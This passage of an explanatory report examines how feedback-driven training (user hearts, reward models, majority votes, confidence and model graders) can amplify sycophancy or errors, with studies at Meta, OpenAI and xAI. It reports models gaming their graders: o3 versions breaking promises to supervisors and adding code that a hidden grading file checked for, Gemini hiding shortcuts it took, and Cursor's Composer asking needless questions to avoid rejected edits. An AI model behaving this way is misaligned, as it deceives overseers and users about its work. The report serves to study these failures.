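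The exponential gives a few very popular answers a lot of weight. Suppose a user mistakenly writes that muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising. The starting model corrects the user 80% of the time and agrees 20% of the time. Every correction gets a reward of 1. Three-quarters of the agreeing answers are flat and get a reward of 0, and the rest are warm and encouraging and get a reward of 3. The average reward is 1 for correcting and 0.75 for agreeing.

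| Optimisation pressure $\tau$ | Share of answers that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 19.7% |
| 0.5 | 22.1% |
| 1 | 34.7% |
| 2 | 77.5% |

Very light training makes the model slightly more truthful, as one would predict from the average rewards. Above a pressure of about 0.26, training makes it less truthful, because the warm, agreeing answers gain more than all the others. A company that compared average rewards, or tested the model only after light training, would expect further training to make it more truthful.

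### From raters' preferences to the reward

Companies usually get the reward from a reward model, which they train to predict which of two answers people will prefer. The standard Bradley-Terry model applies the earlier model of choice to pairs, so the first answer's reward minus the second's is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer the first.

Shapira and colleagues prove that if people's preferences fit this model, the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers equals the average log-odds that the agreeing answer wins a comparison between the two. Agreeing answers can therefore win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward. Suppose nine-tenths of them win 60% of their comparisons with corrections, and the other tenth win only 1%. Agreeing answers then win 54% of all comparisons, but their average reward is slightly lower than that of corrections. Even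 so, any pressure above about 0.1 increases agreement, because training discards the bad tenth and keeps the rest.

Raters may prefer agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second effect is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. They did not test this, but thumbs-up ratings in chat products work this way, so a user who holds a false belief also rates the answer that addresses it.

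### How often the reward favours agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models score agreement with the user above correct answers. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply, and generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 correct ones for each prompt. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts, with similar results for three reward models of very different sizes. Some of the difference in reward may reflect style, because the researchers used different instructions to produce the two sets of answers.

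They then strengthened the selection by generating more and more candidates and keeping the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, the model agreed with false beliefs more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less often on the others. Selecting with the same reward model can therefore correct a system on most questions and make it worse on a large minority, much as in the earlier example of ten questions.

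Other evidence suggests that people prefer agreement less strongly than this might imply. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three public datasets in which people chose between chatbot answers, using an automated grader that matched human judgements about 92% of the time. In the dataset with the largest gap, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In the dataset with the smallest gap, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, for instance because the user was right.

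The exceptions matter for systems that learn from their users. When people made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own prompts. It was 3.4 points among crowdworkers who imagined having written the request, and slightly negative in a dataset that sampled annotators in five countries to study diverse values. This pattern fits the conjecture, but the datasets also differ in their prompts and instructions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of judging one's own conversation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these choices, but optimisation could turn even a modest preference into a large change in behaviour.

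Information about the user can make a model more agreeable, as training can. Across 14 models, placing a description of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. OpenAI said that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations can make sycophancy worse in some cases. A company that stores user profiles may therefore collect ratings on answers that were already biased towards agreeing with the user.

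### A penalty for agreeing

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\tau}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the muscle example at a pressure of 1, $m_1$ is 5.77 and $m_0$ is 2.72, so the penalty is 0.75. With this penalty, training leaves agreement at its initial 20% instead of raising it to 34.7%. Among all models that agree no more often than the starting model, the resulting model is the closest to what ordinary training would have produced, so it keeps as much as possible of what else the model learns from the reward.

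The penalty prevents sycophancy from increasing but does not remove what was there at the start. It also applies only to prompts in which the user's belief is false, because a penalty on all agreement would teach the model to contradict people who are right. Identifying those prompts requires evidence about the truth that users' ratings do not contain. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty themselves, but they cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which a penalty on agreement reduced sycophancy.

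### Training on heart reactions

A production test at Meta shows how training can spread a behaviour that merely accompanies user approval. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would give a reply a Love reaction (a heart). They added this reward to existing ones for helpfulness and safety, then randomly assigned users to a baseline model or to one of two versions trained with different weights on the Love reward.

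| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the Love reward | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Training made the model say goodbye more often, as the covariance condition would predict. The most aggressively trained version sometimes said goodbye in consecutive replies, and both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

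Only about one reply in a thousand received a heart, so the 28% increase amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million replies. Hearts cluster in emotional conversations, personal writing and recommendations. Han and colleagues found their reward model poor at telling factual from non-factual answers, and they advise using it only alongside separate checks of factuality, helpfulness and safety.

### CharacterFlywheel, a loop built for engagement

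*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes another production loop, this one at Meta, in unusual detail. It covers 15 successive versions of a social chat model, developed between January 2024 and April 2025, that people use to talk to AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta's stated goal is engagement. The company launched the product publicly in July 2024, after seven versions.

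Each cycle begins with conversations from the current version. Software filters them for privacy and safety, removes near-duplicates and adjusts the mix so that, for example, at least 10% of the sample is opening exchanges and no character supplies more than 3% of the conversations. Paid annotators then choose the more engaging of two replies, flag faults and rewrite poor answers. Engineers use these choices to train the main reward model. They also train smaller models to predict users' behaviour, such as whether someone will continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up.

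Next, candidate models write several replies to each sampled prompt. The software keeps the highest-scoring reply if it clears a threshold, and the next version trains on the kept replies. Further training then optimises the reward directly. Finally, Meta runs a seven-day A/B test. Engagement breadth measures how regularly people use the product, and engagement depth measures how much its users use it.

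Seven of the eight versions that Meta deployed after the launch improved on their baseline, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions also fell, from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. Nie and colleagues call the process self-correcting, because faults such as needless refusals, a preachy tone and too many emojis rose in some versions and then receded. The team measured all of these faults and adjusted the training when they increased.

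Hiding a fault from the reward model may not be enough to reduce it. In one experiment, the engineers removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, but the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues attribute the rise to the model being trained copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

### The failure of version 12

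Before an A/B test, the team measures how often a reward model prefers the new version's replies to the old version's. This win rate was usually between 50% and 65% for successful versions. Version 12 scored 70.7% on prompts from user traffic but 43.7% on prompts from internal traffic, where staff and contractors had chatted with the model. In the A/B test, breadth rose by 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%.

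Nie and colleagues conclude that training had overfitted the chatbot to the reward model, pushing it towards replies unlike those the annotators had judged, where the reward model's scores were unreliable. Other results in the report show how quickly reward models become less accurate. They predicted annotators' choices in later batches of live chats only 50–55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

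The team now treats a large gap between the two win rates as a warning. It also keeps the win rate below 65%, ideally at 60%. Versions 13 to 15 followed these rules, and engagement rose again. The limits are based on one clear failure and a few successes, so another product might need different ones.

A limit on each version does not limit the total change. Under the Bradley–Terry model with a fixed reward, a 60% win rate means odds of 1.5 to 1. After eight successive versions at that rate, the odds would be about 26 to 1, so the last version would beat the original 96% of the time. Meta keeps retraining its reward models, so this calculation does not describe its actual versions. But a loop that slightly favours flattery could stay within the limit every time and still end up very sycophantic.

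### Would the same loop serve a truthful or beneficial system?

Meta caught the problem with version 12 because its A/B test measured real users' engagement, which was the product's declared goal. The reward model was only a proxy for engagement, and the test showed that the proxy had failed. OpenAI's A/B tests could not catch GPT-4o's problem in the same way, because user approval and daily return are themselves only proxies for good advice.

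If a company used Meta's loop to train an assistant it presented as accurate, annotators would still choose the more engaging reply and the A/B test would still reward engagement. A false answer that kept people talking would pass both checks. The company could follow every rule Meta's team adopted after version 12 and still not notice the problem, because those rules compare one measure of engagement with another.

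Meta ran standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, aiming only to keep performance robust. Version 7 scored lower than the general-purpose Llama model it came from on all eight tests that Nie and colleagues compare. Scores fell from 83.6% to 79.5% on general knowledge, from 68.0% to 50.5% on difficult maths and from 86.0% to 66.6% on one coding test. Version 7 predates the public launch, and fine-tuning for casual chat could cause such losses without any feedback from users. Still, the scores show that a model can become more engaging while its answers to factual and technical questions get worse.

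Engagement is also a doubtful measure of benefit. OpenAI's spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company pays attention to whether users return because their return shows that ChatGPT is useful. That is reasonable for someone who returns to finish a piece of work. But when OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. In either case, the company could not tell from a rise in engagement depth whether its users were better off.

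### When user feedback tracks the truth

Users know things that experts miss. Han and colleagues argue that annotators who follow a company's guidelines may not share the priorities of the people who use the product. They trained a reward model to predict users' reactions, and its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of Love reactions across ten model versions. Users' own judgement is close to the ground truth on matters such as whether a reply had the right tone or answered the question they meant to ask.

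Real use also reveals errors that a company's graders overlook or encourage. Meta's chatbot often replied in English to people who wrote in Hindi, and the reward model scored those English replies higher. The engineers found the failures in user traffic and collected new comparisons to correct the reward model. The failure rate on a difficult test set fell from 75% to 1.5%. Negative feedback can be especially useful for finding such problems because, as OpenAI notes, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

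These signals are safer to use for finding problems than for direct training. Nie and colleagues judged models of user behaviour unsuitable for direct optimisation. Users often give a thumbs-up to the chatbot's final answer but not to its clarifying questions, so the signal favours long answers over questions. Users also tend to give it at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The models also gave too much weight to the mood of earlier messages and too little to the latest reply. Meta therefore uses predictions of users' behaviour only as additional scores when it ranks candidate replies.

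User approval is a better signal in programming because users can run the code before deciding whether to keep it. Cursor trained its code-completion model, Tab, on whether programmers accepted or rejected its suggestions. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Cursor's loop for its coding agent, Composer, also uses what happens after an edit. According to daily.dev, a site for software developers, edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

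Composer also learned to delay edits by asking unnecessary questions, which gave users no edit to reject. Meta's signals discouraged questions while Cursor's encouraged them, in both cases because of when users gave feedback, not whether a question was needed. Even code that a programmer keeps may contain an unnoticed security flaw.

The covariance condition applies to truth as well as to sycophancy. If $g$ is 1 for true answers and 0 for false ones, training on user feedback makes the system more truthful exactly when $g$ covaries positively with the exponentiated reward. This is most likely when users can check an answer before they rate it and would suffer from a mistake. Not every user has to check, because a large enough share of checked answers can eliminate a falsehood that people prefer. Checking may be common enough for code that crashes when it is wrong, but most users cannot check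 an answer about how two medicines interact, and they may give a reassuring mistake the same thumbs-up as the truth.

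## When models grade their own corrections

User feedback is slow to collect, and many users can't check the answers they rate, so researchers have tried having models do the grading. They can reward a model's answers for matching its most frequent answer, for the confidence with which it produced them, or for winning another model's approval. All three methods work on questions with no recorded answer, which makes them easy to run on a large scale. They differ in how closely the reward tracks correctness and how long it continues to do so.

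### Training on the majority answer

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a mathematics model on its own majority answers. At each step, the software gives the model 16 problems and collects 32 solutions to each. It treats the most common final answer to each problem as the recorded label and gives a reward of 1 to every solution that reached it and 0 to the rest. It then adjusts the model to make the rewarded solutions more likely. The adjusted model generates the solutions that determine the labels for the next step.

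Suppose a question has one right answer and one wrong one, and the model gives the right answer with probability $p$. If the software takes five independent samples, the right answer wins when it appears at least three times. The general formula for majority voting in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) then gives

$$P(\text{right answer wins}) = 10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

If the next model gives the right answer as often as that answer won the vote, accuracy on the question changes as follows.

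| Round | Model starts at 40% | Model starts at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 60% |
| 1 | 32% | 68% |
| 2 | 19% | 81% |
| 3 | 5% | 95% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The vote reinforces whichever answer is most common, whether or not it is true. Agreement among the samples rises by the same amount in both columns, so a company that tracked only agreement could not tell whether the vote was reinforcing a true answer or a false one.

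As with selection by people, average accuracy can rise while accuracy on some questions falls. If the model starts at 60% on seven questions out of ten and at 40% on the other three, it ends at 100% on the seven and 0% on the three. Its average rises from 54% to 70%, the share of questions on which the right answer was ahead at the start.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for the actual training method. If the majority answer stays the same and every step makes it more likely, the model ends up giving only that answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) also proves that the leading answer's probability approaches 1, whether or not it is correct.

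### How accuracy moved in the experiments

Shafayat and colleagues trained a model that, at its peak, was about twice as accurate on unseen competition problems as it had been at the start. With two of the three training sets, it roughly matched the peak accuracy of a model trained on the correct answers. With the third, a harder set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training on correct answers kept producing gains.

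The reward jumped just as accuracy fell. The model had begun to write near-random text followed by almost the same final answer for every problem, which earns the full reward because identical answers always agree.

He et al. compared five rewards based on a model's own outputs and found that accuracy rose and then fell with all of them. Even with the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps. The number of training problems mattered more than these settings. Over 600 steps, training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more.

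It may seem odd that more problems make things worse. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains it as a race. Some of a model's parameters affect only one problem, while others shift all its answers together, for example towards a favourite number. With $N$ problems, each problem's own parameters get only $1/N$ of the training, but every problem pushes on the shared ones. A small shared drift grows while the model is still undecided on most problems, and shrinks once it has settled on separate answers. In Ding's simplified model, the drift wins if the number of problems exceeds roughly

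$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln\big(F^*/F\big)}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared parameters and $\delta$ is the size of the initial random drift. With three samples per problem, $F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$, where $p$ is the initial probability of the leading answer, and $F^* \approx 0.096$ is the maximum of $F$. If $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, a model that starts with $p = 60\%$ collapses with more than about 660 problems, while one that starts with $p = 70\%$ can handle about 3,400. Confidence protects the model from giving one answer to everything, but the model can still be confidently wrong on particular questions.

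Ding also trained a small language model with and without the shared direction. Removing the direction prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. The theory ranked training runs by risk fairly well, but it underestimated how often they collapsed.

Some remedies bring in information from outside the loop. Shafayat and colleagues could stop training near the peak by testing the model on 1% of the DAPO problems, with known answers. Training on only the easiest third of the problems also delayed the collapse. So did taking all the labels from the original model, although this preserves that model's mistakes. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that voting across rephrased versions of each question stayed accurate in tests where the accuracy of ordinary voting fell sharply.

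The effect of majority voting also depends on the model's earlier training. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that voting helped only models that already specialised in mathematics. A general model trained on science questions improved at first but collapsed after 500 steps. A Llama model made substantial gains from voting only after the researchers trained it on worked solutions with correct final answers.

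### Why wrong votes can cancel out

The two-answer example treats each question separately, but real training adjusts one set of parameters using many questions at once. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) trained models on large batches of questions and found that a question's own solutions accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. The rest came from other questions, so a wrong vote on one question had little effect on the model's output there.

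This lets a model correct answers that its majority vote got wrong, which is impossible in the example. Of 134 hard test problems, 66 initially had a wrong majority answer. After 20 steps of training on votes from other problems, 13 of those 66 had a correct majority answer, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce.

The effect of grading errors depends mostly on whether they push the model in the same direction. Suppose a grader reverses each reward at random with probability $\varepsilon$. Wilson and colleagues prove that the average update is then $(1-2\varepsilon)$ times the update from correct labels. With 20% errors, the model learns at 60% of the speed but still in the right direction.

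Errors that follow a common rule are much worse than random ones. In one test, the researchers again reversed about 20% of the rewards, but this time they marked long correct answers as wrong and short incorrect ones as right. They measured how closely the resulting update matched the correct one, with 1 meaning the same direction and 0 meaning no relation. The match was about 1 with random errors and 0.29 with the length rule. When the rule affected 31% of rewards, the match fell below zero, so training would have made the model worse.

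The errors in majority votes on mathematics problems behaved almost like random ones, but correct labels still gave better results. Over 20 steps, the accuracy of the model's majority answer on a set of 500 problems rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with correct labels. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to do worst where the same error recurs across many questions, as with a widespread misconception, and more questions of that kind would reinforce the error.

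### Training on confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its confidence is high when nearly all the probability is on one token. Software can average this confidence over a whole answer and use the average as the reward. This method doesn't require a vote, so it also works for programs and other outputs that have no short final answer to compare.

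In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested three confidence rewards on mathematics problems. Most models improved for about 20 training steps and then declined, in some cases to below their starting accuracy. The early gains came mainly from following instructions better, and the models' reasoning improved only slightly. However, a model specialised in mathematics kept improving.

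*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared confidence rewards with rewards for passing real tests in programming. The best confidence method reached 16.6% accuracy at step 30 and then declined, and another fell to 9.3% by step 200. The model trained on real tests improved more slowly but steadily, reaching 15.4% at step 100. Under the confidence rewards, shorter answers scored as more confident, so the model stopped writing out the reasoning that hard problems require, and average answers shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049.

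He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, using a confidence reward. On 22 of them, the model only became more confident in its first answer. Two answers changed from wrong to right, and one from right to wrong.

Using confidence more selectively works better. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) first confirmed the usual problem. When they rewarded two models for average confidence, the models became more confident while their accuracy on validation problems fell to zero. They then ranked the tokens in each answer by confidence and compared answers at several points in the ranking, from the highest-confidence tokens to the lowest. They rewarded an answer only if it beat at least three-quarters of the other answers to the same question.

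Average accuracy on 12 tests rose from 24.0% to 39.2% for one Qwen model and from 39.2% to 45.3% for another. Training on correct answers gave lower results, 36.1% and 43.8%. A Llama model gained only 1.5 percentage points. Confidence therefore contains information about correctness in mathematics, at least for some models. These runs didn't collapse at the point where simpler methods fail, but they don't show that the gains would continue indefinitely.

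### Another model as the grader

A separate model can grade each answer against a marking guide or from its own knowledge. Suppose the grader approves right answers with probability $a$ and wrong ones with probability $b$, and the next version trains on the approved answers. Each round multiplies the odds of the right answer by $a/b$, as in the earlier examples where people did the selecting.

If the grader approves 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, a model that starts at 40% accuracy rises to 73% and then 91%. The grader can overturn the leading answer, which a majority vote can't do in the two-answer example. But if the grader shares the model's mistake on a question, it might approve only 30% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. Accuracy then falls from 40% to 25% and then 14%.

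Grading helps most when checking an answer is easier than producing it, because the grader can then separate right from wrong more reliably. For example, finding the two primes whose product is 8,633 is harder than checking that 89 times 97 gives that result. The grader's mistakes must also be independent of the model's, or the grader will approve the errors it should correct. Independence also matters within a panel of graders. If each of three graders is wrong 20% of the time, their majority vote is wrong about 10% of the time when their errors are independent, but still 20% when they all make the same mistakes.

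Even a model that grades itself can improve when checking is easy enough. A study by He and colleagues tested this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote a solution, then followed a separate instruction to judge whether it was correct. A model already trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60% accuracy to over 80%. A less trained version succeeded with only one of two wordings of the checking instruction. In one run, the grading became less accurate around step 200 as the model exploited weaknesses in it, but then recovered.

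Essays, research and advice have no such simple check, and a grader may favour work that resembles its own. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) tested recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's own research and found that they preferred their own output to better human work. In a loop, this preference would reward the model for sounding like its grader. Related models may also share errors because they learned from similar data. *Survival is the Only Reward* (Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work to warn that a model and its checker tend to drift into "tacit cooperation".

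The bias can also be small. In Wilson and colleagues' comparison on mathematics problems, the updates from an ordinary reward model scored 0.98 for how closely they matched the correct direction. But the remaining error was systematic, so larger batches would not remove it.

### When a model learns what its grader rewards

A model that aims to keep its promises and a model that does whatever its grader rewards behave identically as long as the grader rewards keeping promises. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing tasks and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty. The other set swapped the two preferences. Each copy then got a coding task that it could complete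 only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

The researchers applied this test to versions saved during the training of OpenAI's o3 model. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing tasks, and 24% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions also favored the grader over users or developers more than earlier versions did, though the trend varied between tests.

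Højmark and colleagues found a larger effect in a version of another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, that had been trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

The o3 versions had received no safety training, so these figures do not describe the released product. They do suggest that continued training can make a model more responsive to its grader than to the people the grader is meant to represent. More training with the same grader may not fix this, because a model that predicts the grader correctly already gets the highest score. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which an accidental penalty on written reasoning about shortcuts cut open discussion of them by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning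 them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

### Where proofs, tests and measurements decide

The best evidence for self-training comes from fields where something other than a model's judgement determines whether an answer is right. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. It can serve as an outside check, which is evidence about the truth that neither the system nor anyone with an interest in the result can influence. As He and colleagues point out, the checker's reliability stays the same as the model improves, whereas a model's confidence changes with every round of training.

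Several systems learn this way. AlphaProof trained on millions of mathematics problems that software had translated into formal language. Absolute Zero generates its own programming tasks and runs the code to check its solutions, so it needs no human-written problems. LADDER practises integration, where finding a formula is hard but a computer can test one numerically at a few points. All three can reward a correct answer that the model rarely gives and reject a wrong one that it gives almost every time.

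Two mathematics projects from 2026 show how far AI can go with a strict checker. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 OpenAI agents found a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours, and that a computer checked the proof. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, October 2026) describes how dozens of agents produced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The work exposed errors, most of them minor, in the human proof, which runs to about 15,000 pages. These projects don't show how much of the agents' ability came from self-training, but they do show that a system with a strict checker can correct the published record.

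A checker confirms only that a proof establishes a given formal statement. People still have to decide whether that statement expresses what they meant. OpenAI's proof shows that fluid speeds can become infinite when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Terence Tao (November 2026) reports in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof in November for the case with no outside force. Both statements are true, but only the second shows that a fluid can do this on its own. The same issue arises when software translates problems into formal language. A model may still learn from a mistranslated problem, but a reader who relies on the result could mistake it for a different theorem.

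Program tests leave more room for error because they cover only some of the inputs a program might receive. A model may also learn to pass the tests instead of doing the task. Højmark and colleagues show a version of o3 adding irrelevant text-processing code to a program because a hidden grading file checked for it.

A measurement can be accurate without showing whether a system serves its purpose. Dodgson and colleagues trained a model on its own successful attempts to free storage space in simulated computer networks. Over 12 rounds of retraining, the average space it gained per run rose from about 5 to 26 gigabytes, with most of the increase in the first round. The operating system measured the space, so the model could not earn credit for a plan that only sounded good. But deleting a gigabyte of files that somebody needed would count as much as deleting a gigabyte of rubbish.

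## When the owner decides what counts as an error

A company that cleans up its training text has the same problem as the model that freed storage space, because someone has to decide what is rubbish. If the owner decides, the owner's preferences can shape the next model even if nobody writes a false label.

Suppose a reference work contains 1,000 errors, of which 500 make its owner look better and 500 make it look worse, and readers complain about all of them. Staff investigate 90% of the complaints about unflattering errors and 10% of the complaints about flattering ones, and correct every error they investigate. After one round, 50 unflattering errors and 450 flattering ones remain. Every correction was right, and a company that tracked only the number of errors would see an improvement, because the total halved. But the errors, which were evenly split before, now favour the owner by nine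 to one.

### Ways in that need no false label

An owner's preferences can enter through the choice of sources as well as the choice of which complaints to investigate. Elon Musk founded xAI to build the chatbot Grok. In February 2025, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"*, an xAI employee instructed Grok to ignore sources that described Musk or Donald Trump as spreaders of misinformation. Even if every remaining source had been accurate, Grok's answers about misinformation would still have been lopsided. xAI confirmed the change, called it unauthorised and reversed it.

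Quality filters can have a similar effect without anyone intending it, as when engineers filtered web images using ratings from mostly Western, educated people.

In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026), four AI models rated the neutrality of 2,788 encyclopedia articles about politicians, using the same written definition. DeepSeek's model called 86.9% of the articles neutral, while Anthropic's Claude called only 25% neutral. When the researchers removed the definition for a sample of articles, about one rating in seven changed. So a company using one of these models to find biased text would get a very different number of "errors" depending on the model, and a somewhat different number depending on the guidelines.

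Musk has also acted on his own complaints. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". As WBUR (2025) reports, Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer became "low fertility rates", one of his concerns. Neither answer could be proved wrong from any record, because the greatest threat is a matter of opinion.

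Rewriting gives an owner the most control, because the owner can replace text instead of choosing among existing texts. Wikipedia's licence lets anyone copy and change its articles, and the magazine Prospect describes Ruwiki as a pro-Russian version made this way. One of Ruwiki's sources is the successor to the Great Soviet Encyclopedia, whose purpose was to show the superiority of socialist culture.

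### What Musk announced

In June 2025 Musk proposed a far larger rewrite. Grok would rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and he would then retrain on the result (Axios: *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale*, 2025). He said models trained on uncorrected data contained far too much "garbage".

Musk also asked users of his social network, X, for "divisive facts" to use in training, by which he meant statements that are politically incorrect but true. The fact-checking organisation PolitiFact found that the replies included claims that second-hand smoke is not real and that COVID-19 vaccines caused millions of unexplained deaths. Checking could remove such falsehoods, but the request would still skew the data because it collects true statements that offend one side, from people who follow Musk, and leaves out those that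 offend the other side or nobody.

In September 2025 Musk said that Grok would read a page, decide what was true, partly true, false or missing, and rewrite the page accordingly (Fortune, 2025). He said the same method applied to books, PDFs and websites, according to Telecomlive's *Grok can rewrite Wikipedia to remove falsehoods and add missing context*. The current Grok's judgments would therefore help determine what the next Grok learns. As with majority voting, a mistake the model makes confidently could survive the rewrite. Repeated rounds could also strengthen any preference in the rewriting, as they do when people select outputs.

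### Changes to Grok's instructions

xAI made its quickest changes to Grok by editing the system prompt, without further training. A system prompt is the instructions a chatbot receives before the user's message, and a company can change it within minutes. Fortune (2025) reports that in early July 2025 xAI told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were substantiated. Soon afterwards Grok praised Adolf Hitler, and xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the instruction.

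The New York Times measured the effect of these changes by asking Grok 41 political questions from a research organisation under system prompts that xAI had used at different times (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*). By 11 July, answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion (quoted in FlowingData, 2025), so Musk's instructions did not give him full control over the answers.

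One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the May prompt, Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics. In June, Musk criticised it for saying that right-wing violence "tends to be more deadly", a claim that several studies support. Under the July prompt, Grok said that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. A chatbot can reverse the impression it gives by reporting incidents instead of deaths.

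The reporters replayed old prompts, so their test mainly measured the effect of instructions, not retraining. A business version that ran without these instructions gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini, which suggests that most of the slant in mid-2025 came from the prompts. However, the test measured political direction rather than accuracy, and a move to the left or right can make an answer more or less accurate.

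An owner's views can influence a model even when nobody has told it to follow them. Users found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering. xAI explained that Grok reasoned that it had no opinion of its own, so it looked for what xAI or Musk had said (quoted in Willison, 2025). The company told Grok to rely on independent analysis instead. It also said that following Musk's views was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that it was working on a fix to the underlying model (The Decoder, 2025).

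### How much is known about training

That fix was an announced change to the model itself, which is harder for outsiders to examine than a change to its prompt. In Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points*, the climate scientist Andrew Dessler says that Grok's third version promoted fringe views on climate in a way earlier versions had not. Grok's response to a reporter included the explanation that xAI's efforts to make it politically neutral could have amplified such views. But a chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence about how engineers trained it, and a new prompt could have had the same effect.

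None of these sources shows that xAI has trained a released version of Grok on a rewritten body of knowledge. Outsiders can examine the rewriting part of Musk's plan, however, because xAI published a large amount of it as an encyclopedia.

### What Grok rewrote

Grokipedia opened on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. Musk said programmers had told Grok to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete" (Adair, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*).

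*What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compared nearly all Grokipedia articles with their Wikipedia counterparts. About 56% carried a notice saying that Grok had adapted them from Wikipedia, and these stayed very close to the originals, while the rest differed more. Grok rewrote articles on disputed subjects more often. Among articles on topics that Wikipedia lists as controversial, 93% lacked the notice, compared with about 44% of all articles. Articles on science and technology were more likely to be close copies.

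The two encyclopedias also use different sources. Wikipedia's editors keep a public list that rates sources they often discuss, and the worst are "blacklisted".

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
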